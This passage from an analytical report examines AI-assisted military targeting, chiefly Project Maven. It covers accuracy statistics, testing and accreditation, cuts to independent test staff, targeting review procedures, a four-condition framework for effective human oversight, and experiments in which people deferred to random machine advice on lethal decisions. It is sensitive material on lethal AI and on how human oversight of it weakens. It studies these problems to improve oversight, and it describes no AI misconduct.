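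The mix of objects in the test set matters as much, because precision depends on how common real targets are. Suppose a model finds 90 percent of rocket launchers and wrongly marks 2 percent of everything else. On a test set of 500 launchers and 500 lorries, its precision is 98 percent, meaning that 98 percent of the objects it marks are launchers. In a valley with 20 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, the same model's precision is below half. Accuracy, the share of all objects that the model classifies correctly, is even more misleading, because a model that never marked anything in that valley would be 98 percent accurate.

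### Field trials and the published accuracy figures

In December 2017, after six months of development, Project Maven's team took its first product to the Middle East. The product was a model for recognising objects in video from the small ScanEagle reconnaissance drone. According to a Defense One report cited in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the model could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week into the trials.

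In 2024 Bloomberg published Pentagon data in which human analysts were right 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, falling below 30 percent in bad conditions. The Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* relayed Bloomberg's judgment that the technology was improving but still had a long way to go. By then the 18th Airborne Corps was trying Maven out in the war in Ukraine, which its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue, called "our laboratory." A war offers conditions that no exercise can imitate, but testers have no full list of the real targets, so they can't count the ones the model missed as they could on a training range, where they placed the tanks themselves.

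*Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's 2026 book, describes an earlier comparison in which models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models also had trouble with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

A single accuracy figure does not separate missed tanks from lorries marked as tanks, and the second error is the one that kills civilians. These figures also come from different sensors and tasks, so the drop from 80 percent in 2017 to 60 percent in 2024 does not mean that Maven got worse. Computer vision has improved a great deal since 2024, so current detectors are probably better.

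The Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer figure. When Jon Bateman interviewed Manson for the Carnegie Endowment in March 2026, he complained that the government would not tell the public how the main systems work, "or do they work at all". Manson told NPR (2026) that people had claimed to her that the capacity for error can be limited rather well. She thought the claim needed continual testing.

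### How much a small test proves

Suppose testers give a model 300 cases and it makes no mistakes. A model with a true error rate of 1 percent has a 99 percent chance of getting each case right, so its chance of getting all 300 right is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about one in twenty. By convention, testers who accept a one-in-twenty risk of being wrong say that they have 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. They cannot claim any lower rate, because a model with an error rate of half a percent would pass such a test more than a fifth of the time. A handy approximation is that *n* trials without an error put the upper limit at 3 divided by *n*. To show an error rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean trials. If the model makes a single mistake in 300, the upper limit rises from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

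A model with an error rate of 1 percent can still get a perfect score on a 300-case test. If such a model had nominated all of the roughly 2,000 targets that American forces attacked within 96 hours in Iran, about 20 of its nominations would have been wrong before human review.

The limit also holds only for conditions like those in the test. If the testers spread their 300 cases evenly over desert, snow and jungle, by day and by night, each combination gets 50 cases, and a test with no errors shows only that the error rate in each is below about 6 percent. If all 300 cases are frames of the same ten tanks, the test is closer to ten trials than to 300, and ten trials with no errors are still consistent with an error rate of 26 percent.

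Small tests are much better at exposing a bad model than at showing that a model is good. A model that is wrong 10 percent of the time has only a 4 percent chance of getting through 30 cases without a mistake. A force can therefore reject a poor detector in an afternoon, but showing that a good one is safe enough for a particular use may take months and thousands of hand-labeled images.

### Accreditation, drift and retraining

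Accreditation is an authorised official's decision that a model is good enough for a stated use. The Pentagon has long accredited simulations, which testers use when they can't stage a real battle. Its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) expects programmes to verify, validate and accredit a simulation before anyone relies on it. This includes comparing the simulation's predictions with physical tests. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office rejected one test plan and one master plan that year because the programmes had not provided the resources for this work.

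The practice is newer for targeting models. In 2024 the NGA announced a pilot to accredit models that analyse satellite images. Because the NGA also produced Maven's computer-vision models, the value of its approval depends on how well it separates the people who accredit models from those who build them. Lawyers also review new weapons, but they rely on testers for evidence of what a system does.

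A useful accreditation would specify the sensor, region, season, target types, threshold and model version. A certificate for "vehicle detection" would have covered both Afghanistan and the Philippines, although the success rate in the Philippines was less than half that in Afghanistan.

Drift is the loss of accuracy that occurs when the conditions where a model is used differ from its training data. Moving a unit to a new country can cause it, but it also happens when a unit stays put and snow falls or the enemy starts covering its own launchers with nets.

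The remedy is to collect images of the new conditions, label them and train the model again. The 18th Airborne Corps' 90-day cycle, which Probasco described in 2024, is fast by the standards of defence procurement, and it let engineers correct faults while the soldiers who had found them were still in the same jobs. It also gave the corps a new model four times a year. Retraining on snow can lower accuracy in the desert, so test results for the old version may not hold for the new one. Showing an error rate below 1 percent in each of six conditions takes 1,800 trials without an error, or 7,200 a year for four versions. Engineers can reuse old images to check that accuracy has not fallen in the old conditions, but testing in the new conditions requires new labelled images.

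Those images are hard to get. Jesse Crifasi, a retired army targeting officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, notes that the vast labelled datasets that advanced neural networks need are often unavailable in the field. According to Manson's book, a training set for one Maven algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images.

In practice, monitoring often depends on a soldier noticing that the boxes look wrong. A headquarters could do better with little extra work by having an analyst check a random hundred of the model's nominations each week against imagery from another source, without seeing the model's scores. The analyst could also look for missed targets in a few randomly chosen areas where the model had marked nothing. At a hundred cases a week, a fall from 95 to 90 percent precision could take several weeks to show up clearly, but a collapse like the one in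 the Philippines would be obvious in the first week.

### Testing the model together with its reviewer

Bloomberg's figures compared people against the machine, but a force that says a person reviews every nomination needs to know how often a person using the machine approves a wrong target.

Separate scores are not enough to determine that, as an invented example shows. A model nominates 100 vehicles, of which 80 are launchers and 20 are lorries. In a separate test, reviewers rejected 80 percent of lorries and approved 90 percent of launchers. If they perform the same way on the model's nominations, they approve 72 launchers and 4 lorries, so about 5 percent of the approved targets are wrong. But the model's false positives are the lorries that look most like launchers, perhaps because of a long load under a tarpaulin, rather than a random selection, and people find those hard too. If reviewers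 reject only 40 percent of them, 12 lorries get through and 14 percent of the approved targets are wrong, even though neither the model nor the reviewers have changed since their separate tests.

A better model does not guarantee a better result either. Suppose engineers cut the false positives from 20 in 100 to 5. Reviewers who have seen almost nothing but correct boxes for a week may look less carefully, and if they catch only one of the five lorries, 4 still get through, as many as in the first case. Experiments on reviewers are needed to show how people actually behave in this position, but the example shows why a force cannot infer the joint error rate from a model's score.

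In a proper joint test, ordinary soldiers would have the screen, staffing and time limit they will have in war, and testers would plant known false nominations among the real ones. The testers would count wrong approvals and wrong rejections, then repeat the exercise with soldiers working without the software. DOT&E's annual report does call for testers to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, and notes that surveys are often the only way to do it. Surveys can reveal that a display is confusing, but they can't reveal a wrong approval, because a soldier who mistook a lorry for a launcher will report that everything went well.

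The time limits in such a test go out of date first. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's account that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before engineers added language models and 5,000 afterwards, while the ability to cross-check eroded. If the same number of staff handle all 5,000, each target gets a fifth of the attention it got before, and a joint test run at the old pace no longer applies.

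Within the army, Crifasi lists among the lessons of recent research that time is "the most compelling performance metric" for AI in targeting. He also insists that commanders must keep the final decision on lethal force, and that doctrine should specify when a person has to step in. But a test that mainly measures time will favour the cell that approves everything immediately, unless the testers count errors just as carefully.

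### What the acquisition rules require

Programme offices usually test what the rules require. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, published in June, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the rules of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's standard route for buying software. Under this pathway, an office first writes a set of plans and then delivers the product in short cycles.

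The researchers invented a programme, "Targeting AI", to see what the rules would require of it. It combines imagery, radar and signals reports and recommends targets to a person, who makes the final decision. For comparison, they invented a conventional programme that plans fuel-efficient flights. They took both through the planning phase and, for each of five concerns, checked whether the applicable policies gave the office something definite to act on. They rated the guidance Explicit if it contained a direct mandate, a role, a trigger or required content, Partial if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and Absent if there was none.

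The existing rules were generally adequate for the flight planner. For Targeting AI, only testing was rated Explicit. Data governance, cybersecurity and traceability, management after fielding, and human oversight were all rated Partial.

Human oversight got that rating even though the Pentagon's AI ethics principles and responsible-AI strategy set expectations about accountability, limits on use and the ability to switch a system off. The pathway's core instruction requires no oversight plan and no review at which someone must confirm that an operator can override the system, so an office could move from planning to development without anyone having checked. A person reviewing the flight planner's output confirms a calculation from known inputs, but the operator of Targeting AI has to recognise when the model is outside the conditions it can handle. Lugo and Davis found no instruction in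 the standard documents for an office to plan for that.

The good rating for testing depends on supplementary guidance from the Chief Digital and AI Office, because the pathway's own instructions contain little about models whose behaviour varies with conditions. An office that overlooks this guidance may test a targeting model as though it were ordinary software. Lugo and Davis see a similar risk after fielding, since no document specifies how much accuracy a model may lose before someone must retrain or re-approve it. They fear that offices will treat a retrained model as a routine update and skip the checks.

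The study rates the AI-specific advice on testing as Explicit and the advice on human oversight as Partial, although both sit in supplementary documents. The difference is defensible because every programme must write a test strategy, where the testing advice can be applied, and there is no equivalent document for oversight. Still, one of the two researchers, the one with experience in defence acquisition, did all the rating, so there is no measure of how far a second person would have agreed. The study also covers documents and not practice, and an office could choose to write its own oversight plan. The firmest finding, which anyone can check by reading the instruction, is that nothing obliges an office to write one.

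The problem may be worse for Maven than the finding suggests. Lugo and Davis point out that the Pentagon buys some AI through licences and platform contracts, including large awards to Palantir, rather than having an office develop it as a programme. The 2026 order on Maven Smart System's oversight also makes the Chief Digital and AI Office, which publishes the guidance on testing AI, responsible for the product.

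### Independent testers and the 2025 cuts

In operational testing, ordinary troops use the finished system in conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) lists the main test agencies as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force and the Air Force Test Center. DOT&E oversees the testing of major programmes, approves test plans, and reports to Congress and the defence secretary. Its duties date from a 1983 law meant to ensure that weapons work in combat whatever the pressure to buy them.

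In fiscal 2025 DOT&E had enough evidence to judge the combat effectiveness of 11 systems and found four of them effective, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years. It also assessed 26 tests and considered 16 adequate, six partly adequate and four inadequate. The problems included fielding systems early without an operational test and testing versions that differed from the ones troops received.

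DOT&E's annual report has no entry on Maven, and Maven is not among the 173 systems on the office's public oversight list of 30 September 2025. The list includes another targeting system, the army's Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node. Maven seems to qualify, since the criteria include strong interest from Congress or the Pentagon and equipment that enables a critical combat mission. Its absence does not prove that it has had no independent test. DOT&E also oversees classified programmes, the services run their own tests, and the order to make Maven a permanent budget line came six months after the list. But the public has not seen the results of any independent test of Maven.

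The office has also shrunk. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut staff and drop functions that were redundant or not required by law. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The report's tables list 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 the following January. The land warfare team went from 19 to four and then five. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported a cut of nearly 100 civilian posts, which does not match those tables.

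The oversight list shrank at the same time, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, though DOT&E attributes part of the fall to a review that merged some entries. The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They had an interest in saying so, but they are also the people best placed to know. They also feared that the services could use a fast-track route to avoid some testing. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of fast-track programmes, and that its list included just 15 of them in February 2026.

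GAO also found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, and there is a reasonable case for changing how the office works. DOT&E wants to reduce or abolish the separation between contractor, developer and operational tests, so that testers find faults while they are cheap to fix. In December 2025 GAO recommended involving testers early in a programme's planning and testing in repeated rounds with input from users. That would suit software that changes every 90 days much better than one large test at the end. It also requires enough testers who can disagree with the developers they work beside. The testers need the developers' data as well, and air force officials working on a new training jet had difficulty getting such data on time.

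Outsiders may find it harder to follow this testing in future. According to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have asked Hegseth to justify both the cuts and his decision to classify weapons test reports that the office used to publish. Commanders with the right clearance could presumably still read those reports, but journalists, who have supplied nearly all the public accuracy figures for Maven, would lose access to them.

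## What does the person who approves a target check, and what can they stop?

Testing can show a headquarters roughly how often a model is wrong, but several reviewers and one approving officer have to work out whether a particular target nomination is one of its mistakes.

An invented example shows the information each of them has. A force wants to stop rocket fire on a port. Its software has detected launchers beside a long farm shed on three dates in the past month. It nominates the shed as a suspected rocket store, with a confidence score of 0.93 and an aircraft and bomb already matched to it.

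### What each reviewer asks

The imagery analyst has to decide whether the pictures show what the software reports. She can enlarge the three detections, measure the vehicles, and look for radar images or intercepted radio traffic from the same dates. She won't see the days when the detector marked nothing unless she looks for them. If satellites photographed the farm 40 other times with only hay trailers outside, the shed seems much less likely to be a rocket store, but a list of detections includes only the three days that suggest it is one.

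The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) sets out in detail the formal procedure that follows when American forces plan a target in advance. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) drew attention to its warning, in bold type, that careless target development can, in extreme cases, harm the United States and its allies strategically. Until an official with the right authority validates the shed, it is only a "candidate target". Staff at the command who did not prepare the folder check that it is complete. The command can then ask the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to vet it.

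These agencies check nine things, including the shed's location, its function, its importance to the enemy and the sources behind each claim. Each agency votes only on what its own kind of intelligence shows. It can concur, concur with comments, nonconcur or abstain, and it must abstain if it has no information of its own. If an agency doesn't answer, the staff must tell the officer who validates the target and cannot record the silence as an abstention. The vote is probably the best check in the chain, because it brings in people with evidence that did not come through the targeting software. It is weaker when two agencies concur because of the same intercept.

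Vetting is also optional, though the 2016 standards warn commanders that skipping it may significantly increase their risk. Because the agencies can't examine everything, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) reserved vetting for targets that a commander thinks the staff could easily mischaracterise or that may have both military and civilian uses. The votes do not limit the commander's authority to strike. Concentrating scarce experts on the doubtful cases makes sense, but someone has to recognise the shed as doubtful first, and a busy staff has little reason to question a score of 0.93.

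A collateral-damage analyst checks who else is at the target, using a map of nearby buildings, estimates of how many people are in them by day and by night, and the no-strike list. The expected casualties can depend heavily on the hour. A training slide by Van Hoofstat (2018) gives the example of a headquarters with an estimate of 250 casualties in a daytime attack and 12 at night, and the sheet carries the instruction "Night time attack only". At the farm, the software has removed nothing from view, but its detector was trained on launchers. It puts no box around seasonal workers who sleep in the shed, so the absence of boxes doesn't show that the place is empty.

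The legal adviser asks whether the strike is lawful, usually working from the folder rather than the images. By then, "these shapes are probably launchers" may have become "rocket storage facility". A lawyer can apply the law correctly to that phrase and still approve an attack on a barn, so it is useful to ask how anyone knows what is there. The adviser then recommends for or against the target and proposes restrictions. American staffs validate a target once for planning and again for engagement, which may be months later.

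British forces also ask whether a lawful strike is wise. In UK doctrine, according to an article in War on the Rocks, the legal adviser considers "could we" and a policy adviser "should we". The article gives the example of a commander responsible for many coalition deaths, whose compound the force could lawfully hit. He is also in secret talks about a ceasefire, and the compound is near a site of great cultural importance. A strike would almost certainly end the talks, but he is about to move, and nobody knows where. In the case of the shed, the farmer's relatives might be the people who tell the force where launchers are hidden. The imagery would not show that, and it would not affect the ranking unless someone had entered it in the database.

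The approving officer gets a summary of all this and has to decide whether the shed is worth sending an aircraft that could go elsewhere. The officer sees a ranked list, and War on the Rocks uses the phrase "triage trap" for the danger that such a ranking determines which options a commander considers. The list also omits rejected nominations. An officer who knew that analysts had thrown out half of this detector's nominations that day would trust the 0.93 less.

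### What they can stop

Rejecting the shed is only one kind of override. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who correct single outputs as they appear from people who watch results over weeks and retrain, redesign or restrict the system. The options in a targeting headquarters are roughly as follows, though commands divide the authority differently.

| Override | Who can order it | What it costs |
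|---|---|---|
| Reject the nomination | The approving officer; reviewers can send it back or advise against it | An explanation, and the chance that the shed does hold rockets |
| Change the strike: another hour, a smaller bomb | The approving officer, usually on a reviewer's advice | Delay, during which the rockets may leave |
| Get fresh imagery | Any reviewer can ask; whoever controls the drones decides | Flying time taken from another task |
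| Refer it to a more senior officer | Any reviewer or approving officer | Time, and some standing if the senior officer thinks it trivial |
| Put the site on a restricted or no-strike list | The officer who validates targets, or staff who manage the list | Paperwork, and a target the force may later want |
| Refuse a nation's participation | That nation's representative in a coalition | Friction with allies, who may strike anyway |
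| Raise the threshold | The commander who set it, or a delegate | More missed launchers |
| Suspend the model | The commander of the headquarters | A return to manual work |
| Break off the attack | The crew | A wasted flight, perhaps a second one under fire |

Refusing a target takes more work than agreeing to one, partly because of the paperwork. Under the 2016 standards, an agency that votes nonconcur must give its reasons, while one that concurs need not. When an officer restricts a target, the record must include the reason, the duration and who may lift the restriction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also caution commanders that removing one apparently isolated target can make a whole list ineffective. Each rule is reasonable by itself, and investigators would want those records.

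Rejecting the shed also leaves the detector unchanged. If it mistook hay trailers for launchers, it will do so again on the next satellite pass, at this farm and others. The analyst has to report the pattern to someone who can retrain the model or raise its threshold, and that person may work for a contractor in another country. At least five people handle the shed's case, and Gaube and colleagues found a related weakness when they applied their framework to hiring, where having two formally designated overseers created a risk that neither would feel responsible.

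Suspending the model disrupts targeting more when the model has replaced more staff. The soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps who switched off a failing algorithm could still read the images themselves. A cell of 20 people that relies on software to do the work of a much larger staff would lose most of that day's targets if it switched the software off.

A national representative can veto a target by playing a "red card". Burak Oktenli points out in RUSI's *The Hour That Worked* that the representative needs time to see the target, the intelligence and the legal basis before using it. If the targeting cycle shrinks to seconds, the right to veto still exists but nobody can exercise it. He thinks NATO's current standards do not resolve this problem.

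### Four conditions for real oversight

A right that nobody has time to exercise is an example of what Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call a pseudo-option. These computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers wanted a definition of effective oversight that would hold across fields. They take its purpose to be reducing risk, and they count a person's oversight as effective if and only if it meets four conditions, each necessary for reliably averting a harm: causal power (some available action would avert the harm), epistemic access (the person knows that the harm is coming and which action would stop it), self-control (the person is able to carry that action through) and fitting intentions (the person wants to).

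**Causal power** is the ability to make a difference to the system or its effects. The officer who can refuse the strike on the shed has it. An agency that votes nonconcur has only influence, because the commander may go ahead anyway. If the staff routinely ignore such votes, or if a rejected shed comes back on the next list with no note attached, the objection is a pseudo-option. An unattractive option is still a real one, so an officer who would have to explain a refusal to an angry general still has causal power.

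**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation to choose well. For the shed, the officer would need to know what the detector reacted to, what it tends to confuse with launchers, what the farm looked like on the other 40 days, and who sleeps there. Khyati Singh's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) proposes testing whether the operator can explain why the system recommended this target and what it cannot tell apart, such as a fighter carrying a weapon and a civilian carrying a shovel. An officer who can say only "the score was 0.93" fails this test. Software affects this condition more than the other three, for better and worse, because it supplies most of what the officer knows.

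**Self-control** is the capacity to choose any available course and follow through. Headquarters staff can lose it through severe lack of sleep in the first days of a war, or on long quiet shifts so dull that an ordinary person's attention wanders. Speed alone does not remove it. Sterz and colleagues count a worker who slams a stop button by reflex as in control. A rushed officer may therefore have full self-control and still lack the facts.

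**Fitting intentions** means wanting to do the overseer's job while giving other interests suitable weight. Overseers can fail at this through ill will, but a conflict of roles is a more common cause. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who uses software to find the best job candidates and must also guard against its unfairness. The approving officer is in a similar position, because the officer's task is to stop the rockets and the software offers ways to do so. Sterz and colleagues also suggest that people who must file a report after every override may let a bad output stand if they can't think of a good explanation. An analyst who feels that the shed is wrong, but has to fill in a form that asks for evidence, is in that position.

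This proposal is conceptual and draws on earlier research, and nobody has shown that reviewers who meet all four conditions catch a given share of errors. The terms "sufficient" and "fitting" are deliberately vague because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need to meet the conditions to different degrees. The proposal doesn't specify how much is enough, which is the hardest question for targeting. It is still useful for finding the weak point in a review process. For example, more time would not help an analyst whose vote changes nothing, and a right to refuse does little for an officer who sees only three of 43 pictures.

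Sterz and colleagues also hold that a person is morally responsible for reducing the risk if and only if they meet the first three conditions. People seem to feel something similar. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system in a scenario that ended in a drone crash. Those who had no meaningful choice felt they knew less and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. The experiment measured how people felt afterwards, so it can't show whether they would have caught the fault, but a reviewer who feels detached from the outcome has less reason to look for the other 40 pictures.

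### What 86 seconds per target means

The widely quoted figure of 86 seconds per target comes from dividing the first day of the 2026 war in Iran by its 1,000 targets. That would be the time available for each targeting decision, as War on the Rocks presents it, only if one team made every decision in sequence without a break and nobody had looked at any target before that day.

Teams can work side by side, however. The time per target is

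(teams working at once × hours worked) ÷ nominations considered

Twenty teams working around the clock would have 480 team-hours in 24 hours, or about 29 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. The same number of strikes is therefore consistent with a rushed glance or a fairly careful review, depending on how many teams share the work.

The time available for each target also depends on how many officers can approve targets. If the 20 teams share four such officers, each officer has less than six minutes per target, however long the analysts took. The teams must also read the nominations they reject. If they turned down one in three, they considered 1,500 and had 19 minutes for each.

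Preparation changes this calculation most. If staff had validated 900 of the targets before the war and needed only five minutes to confirm that nothing had changed at each, those checks would take 75 team-hours. The remaining 405 team-hours would allow about four hours for each of the 100 new targets, although a mobile launcher may move before then. Oktenli's main example is a real operation from June 2025, when American bombers dropped 14 very large bombs on two Iranian nuclear sites in roughly 25 minutes, or about one every 107 seconds. Planners and engineers had settled years earlier what to hit and with which weapon, so the time between bombs doesn't show how carefully the force had considered the strikes.

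Preparation probably mattered in 2026 too. In *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, Cancian and Park report that American forces worked through Central Command's long-standing target list on the first day, and that the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after the tenth day. Aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest, but Cancian and Park think the force probably also added targets more slowly once it had used up the list, because people have to identify, validate and plan each new one.

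Under the 2016 vetting norms, agencies normally have ten working days to answer and take about 20 targets per session. Vetting 1,000 targets would take 50 sessions, or about two working years if they ran one after another. An urgent request cuts the wait to 48 hours or less but doesn't give the agencies more analysts. A list of 1,000 targets must therefore have grown over years, gone through many sessions at once, or included many targets that no agency vetted.

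Before anyone can draw a conclusion about review from the 86 seconds, they need to know:

- how many lawyers and approving officers were working at the same time
- how many nominations they rejected
- how many targets staff had validated before the war, and when someone last checked each one
- how much of the day's work was on targets that nobody had seen before
- what the count refers to, since several missiles may hit one target

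The average time between strikes is easy to mistake for the time spent approving each one. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* implies one strike every 48 seconds, though its text counts about 900 missiles, not strikes. According to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, the Israeli military claimed 1,600 targets on its first day against Hezbollah in September 2024, or one every 54 seconds. Ukraine's government says its Delta system supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025, according to the British Parliament's research office, POST. That is one every 43 seconds, but many separate units order those strikes, and no single headquarters makes decisions at that rate. Testimony from Gaza about approvals lasting some 20 seconds is different because it describes single decisions.

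None of this shows that review in Iran was adequate. Work done before a war protects civilians only while the facts stay true, and the 2016 standards account for that. Each command limits how old the intelligence may be, and a target that exceeds the limit should come off the list until staff vet and validate it again. A target within the limit goes back for vetting only if someone has observed a significant change in what it does, so the safeguard depends on someone having looked recently. Oktenli argues that in the strike on the Minab school, no step required anyone to check whether nine-year-old data was still accurate.

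### Does faster data gathering leave more time to judge?

Defenders of these systems reply that the software speeds up everything except the decision, which commanders still make. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, an army information officer who works with AI, makes this case in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026). He cites the U.S. Army's *Army Targeting* (2023), under which commanders remain the final authority on targets and on how much risk to accept. Analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it, and the machine sorts and ranks. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reports that Admiral Cooper gives the same assurance and adds that AI can cut work that takes hours or days to seconds.

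Military doctrine does give the officer authority to stop a strike, which Sterz and colleagues call causal power. That authority matters because without it there would be no one to persuade to call off a strike. But a manual can't show what the officer knew about a particular target. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* raises this worry about over-reliance on AI even if officers review every target before a strike.

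Suppose a team used to spend 97 of every 100 minutes on a target assembling data, the share Cukor recalled, and software now does all of that work. The team can then study each target for 100 minutes instead of three, or keep to three minutes and handle 33 targets in the time it used to spend on one. Commanders choose between these options, or something in between, when they set the number of strikes they expect.

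The Pentagon and its supporters have advertised the number of targets in Iran, which suggests that much of the gain went into volume. But targets prepared in advance may have left reviewers more time than the totals imply. Figures for the time lawyers and officers spent on each new target, before and after Maven, would settle the question.

Copying a site's details by hand from eight systems had some value, because analysts sometimes noticed that two of the systems disagreed. Software can flag such conflicts more reliably if its builders included that function.

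Some planners hope to avoid choosing between speed and safeguards by making the safeguards themselves speed up targeting. UK Defence Journal reports that the team building Britain's Digital Targeting Web, a project to connect sensors, headquarters and weapons, set out a principle of this kind. Tollast, Sylvia and Savill reject it in RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, arguing that legal and ethical checks can no more speed up a targeting cycle than friction can speed up a moving object. Organising a check well can save time, but looking through the other 40 pictures of the farm still takes minutes longer than approving the shed without them, and a commander who wants them looked at has to accept fewer strikes per team.

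Fecteau concedes that time and authority may not be enough. He thinks recommendations that look mathematically certain encourage agreement, and that reviewers may increasingly confirm the model's logic when they should challenge it.

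## How often do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Experimenters can count how often reviewers do what Fecteau fears. The useful number is the catch rate, the share of a machine's wrong nominations that a reviewer rejects.

Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer rejects 30 of the wrong ones, a catch rate of 30 percent, and 45 of the 900 right ones. That leaves 925 approved targets, of which 70, or 7.6 percent, are wrong. Without review, all 100 wrong targets would have remained.

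If the software produces ten times as many nominations and the reviewers keep the same rates, 700 incorrect nominations get through. But reviewers usually have less time for each nomination at that volume, so the catch rate is likely to fall. In the table, reviewers reject 5 percent of correct nominations in every row.

| Nominations | Wrong among them | Catch rate | Approved in total | Wrong ones approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
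|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 30% | 925 | 70 | 7.6% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 30% | 9,250 | 700 | 7.6% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 15% | 9,400 | 850 | 9.0% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 9,500 | 950 | 10.0% |

In the last row, reviewers reject 500 nominations, but they reject wrong ones no more often than right ones, so the approved list has the same share of errors as the software's list. A commander who looks at that total might still conclude that review is working. Diligent reviewers would also struggle to make up for the volume. To keep wrong approvals at 70 with 10,000 nominations, they would have to catch 93 percent of the wrong ones.

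Most experiments report accuracy instead of a catch rate, but a reviewer can catch mistakes and still lower accuracy. The reviewer of the 1,000 nominations decided 885 correctly, rejecting 30 wrong ones and approving 855 right ones. Approving everything would have been correct 900 times. The reviewer therefore lowered accuracy from 90% to 88.5% while sparing 30 people or buildings that were not lawful targets.

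### Following advice that was random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 undergraduates in a laboratory and then 423 American adults online. Each participant played the operator of a drone that visited 12 places. At each place, the participant saw eight grey aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then came back without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were.

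A robot then agreed or disagreed, the participant answered again, and the participant chose whether to fire a missile. To make people take this seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage a drone strike does. The robot had said that it could make mistakes and that the decisions belonged to the participant. Participants did not know that its advice was random.

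When the robot disagreed, the students changed their answer 58 percent of the time and the online participants 67 percent of the time. The students' first answers were right 72 percent of the time, but when the robot had disagreed, their final answers were right only 54 percent of the time. The online participants' accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent, which is worse than random guessing. People who heard the robot agree became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, though its agreement carried no information.

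The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized humanoid in the room influenced the students no more than a projection of it did. Online, people changed their answers 65 percent of the time with a plain machine that gave its verdicts in a text box, and 68 percent of the time with the humanoid. This matters for targeting, where the advice usually appears as a box on a map or a number beside a name.

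Switching to the robot's answer was sometimes reasonable, however. The students' average confidence in their first answer was 55 percent. Suppose a student with that confidence believes the robot is right four times in five. When the two disagree, either the student is right and the robot wrong (a chance of 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11), or the student is wrong and the robot right (0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36). The robot is then about three times as likely to be right, so the student should switch. The mistake was believing in the robot's ability without evidence. The online participants rated its ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9, and those who thought it more intelligent switched to its answer more often.

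Nobody told participants whether their answers were correct, so they had no way to find out that the robot was useless. Targeting staff can be in the same position when nobody inspects a site after a strike. Otherwise the task was very different from theirs, because it tested memory for symbols and gave participants no second source to consult. Holbrook and colleagues write that it bears no resemblance to real military procedures and that researchers should repeat the work with military and police personnel.

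Participants were less willing to reverse a first judgment that civilians were present than one that enemies were. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be more resistant to bad advice to harm than to bad advice to hold fire. A wrong target nomination is bad advice to harm, so the overall figures may somewhat overstate how often people would accept one.

### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a much larger sample of 9,000 adults, a thousand in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or wholly obscured aeroplane belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. After they answered, an adviser gave an opinion, and they could change their answer. The survey varied at random whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human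 analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its opinion was right. Some rounds had no adviser.

People switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. This is far below Holbrook's figures, partly because it includes rounds in which the adviser confirmed the person's answer and gave no reason to switch. Random advice on a question with two possible answers should contradict the person about half the time, so people could have switched after as many as 46 percent of contradictions. Five practice rounds, in which people learned how good they were at the task, may explain some of the remaining gap.

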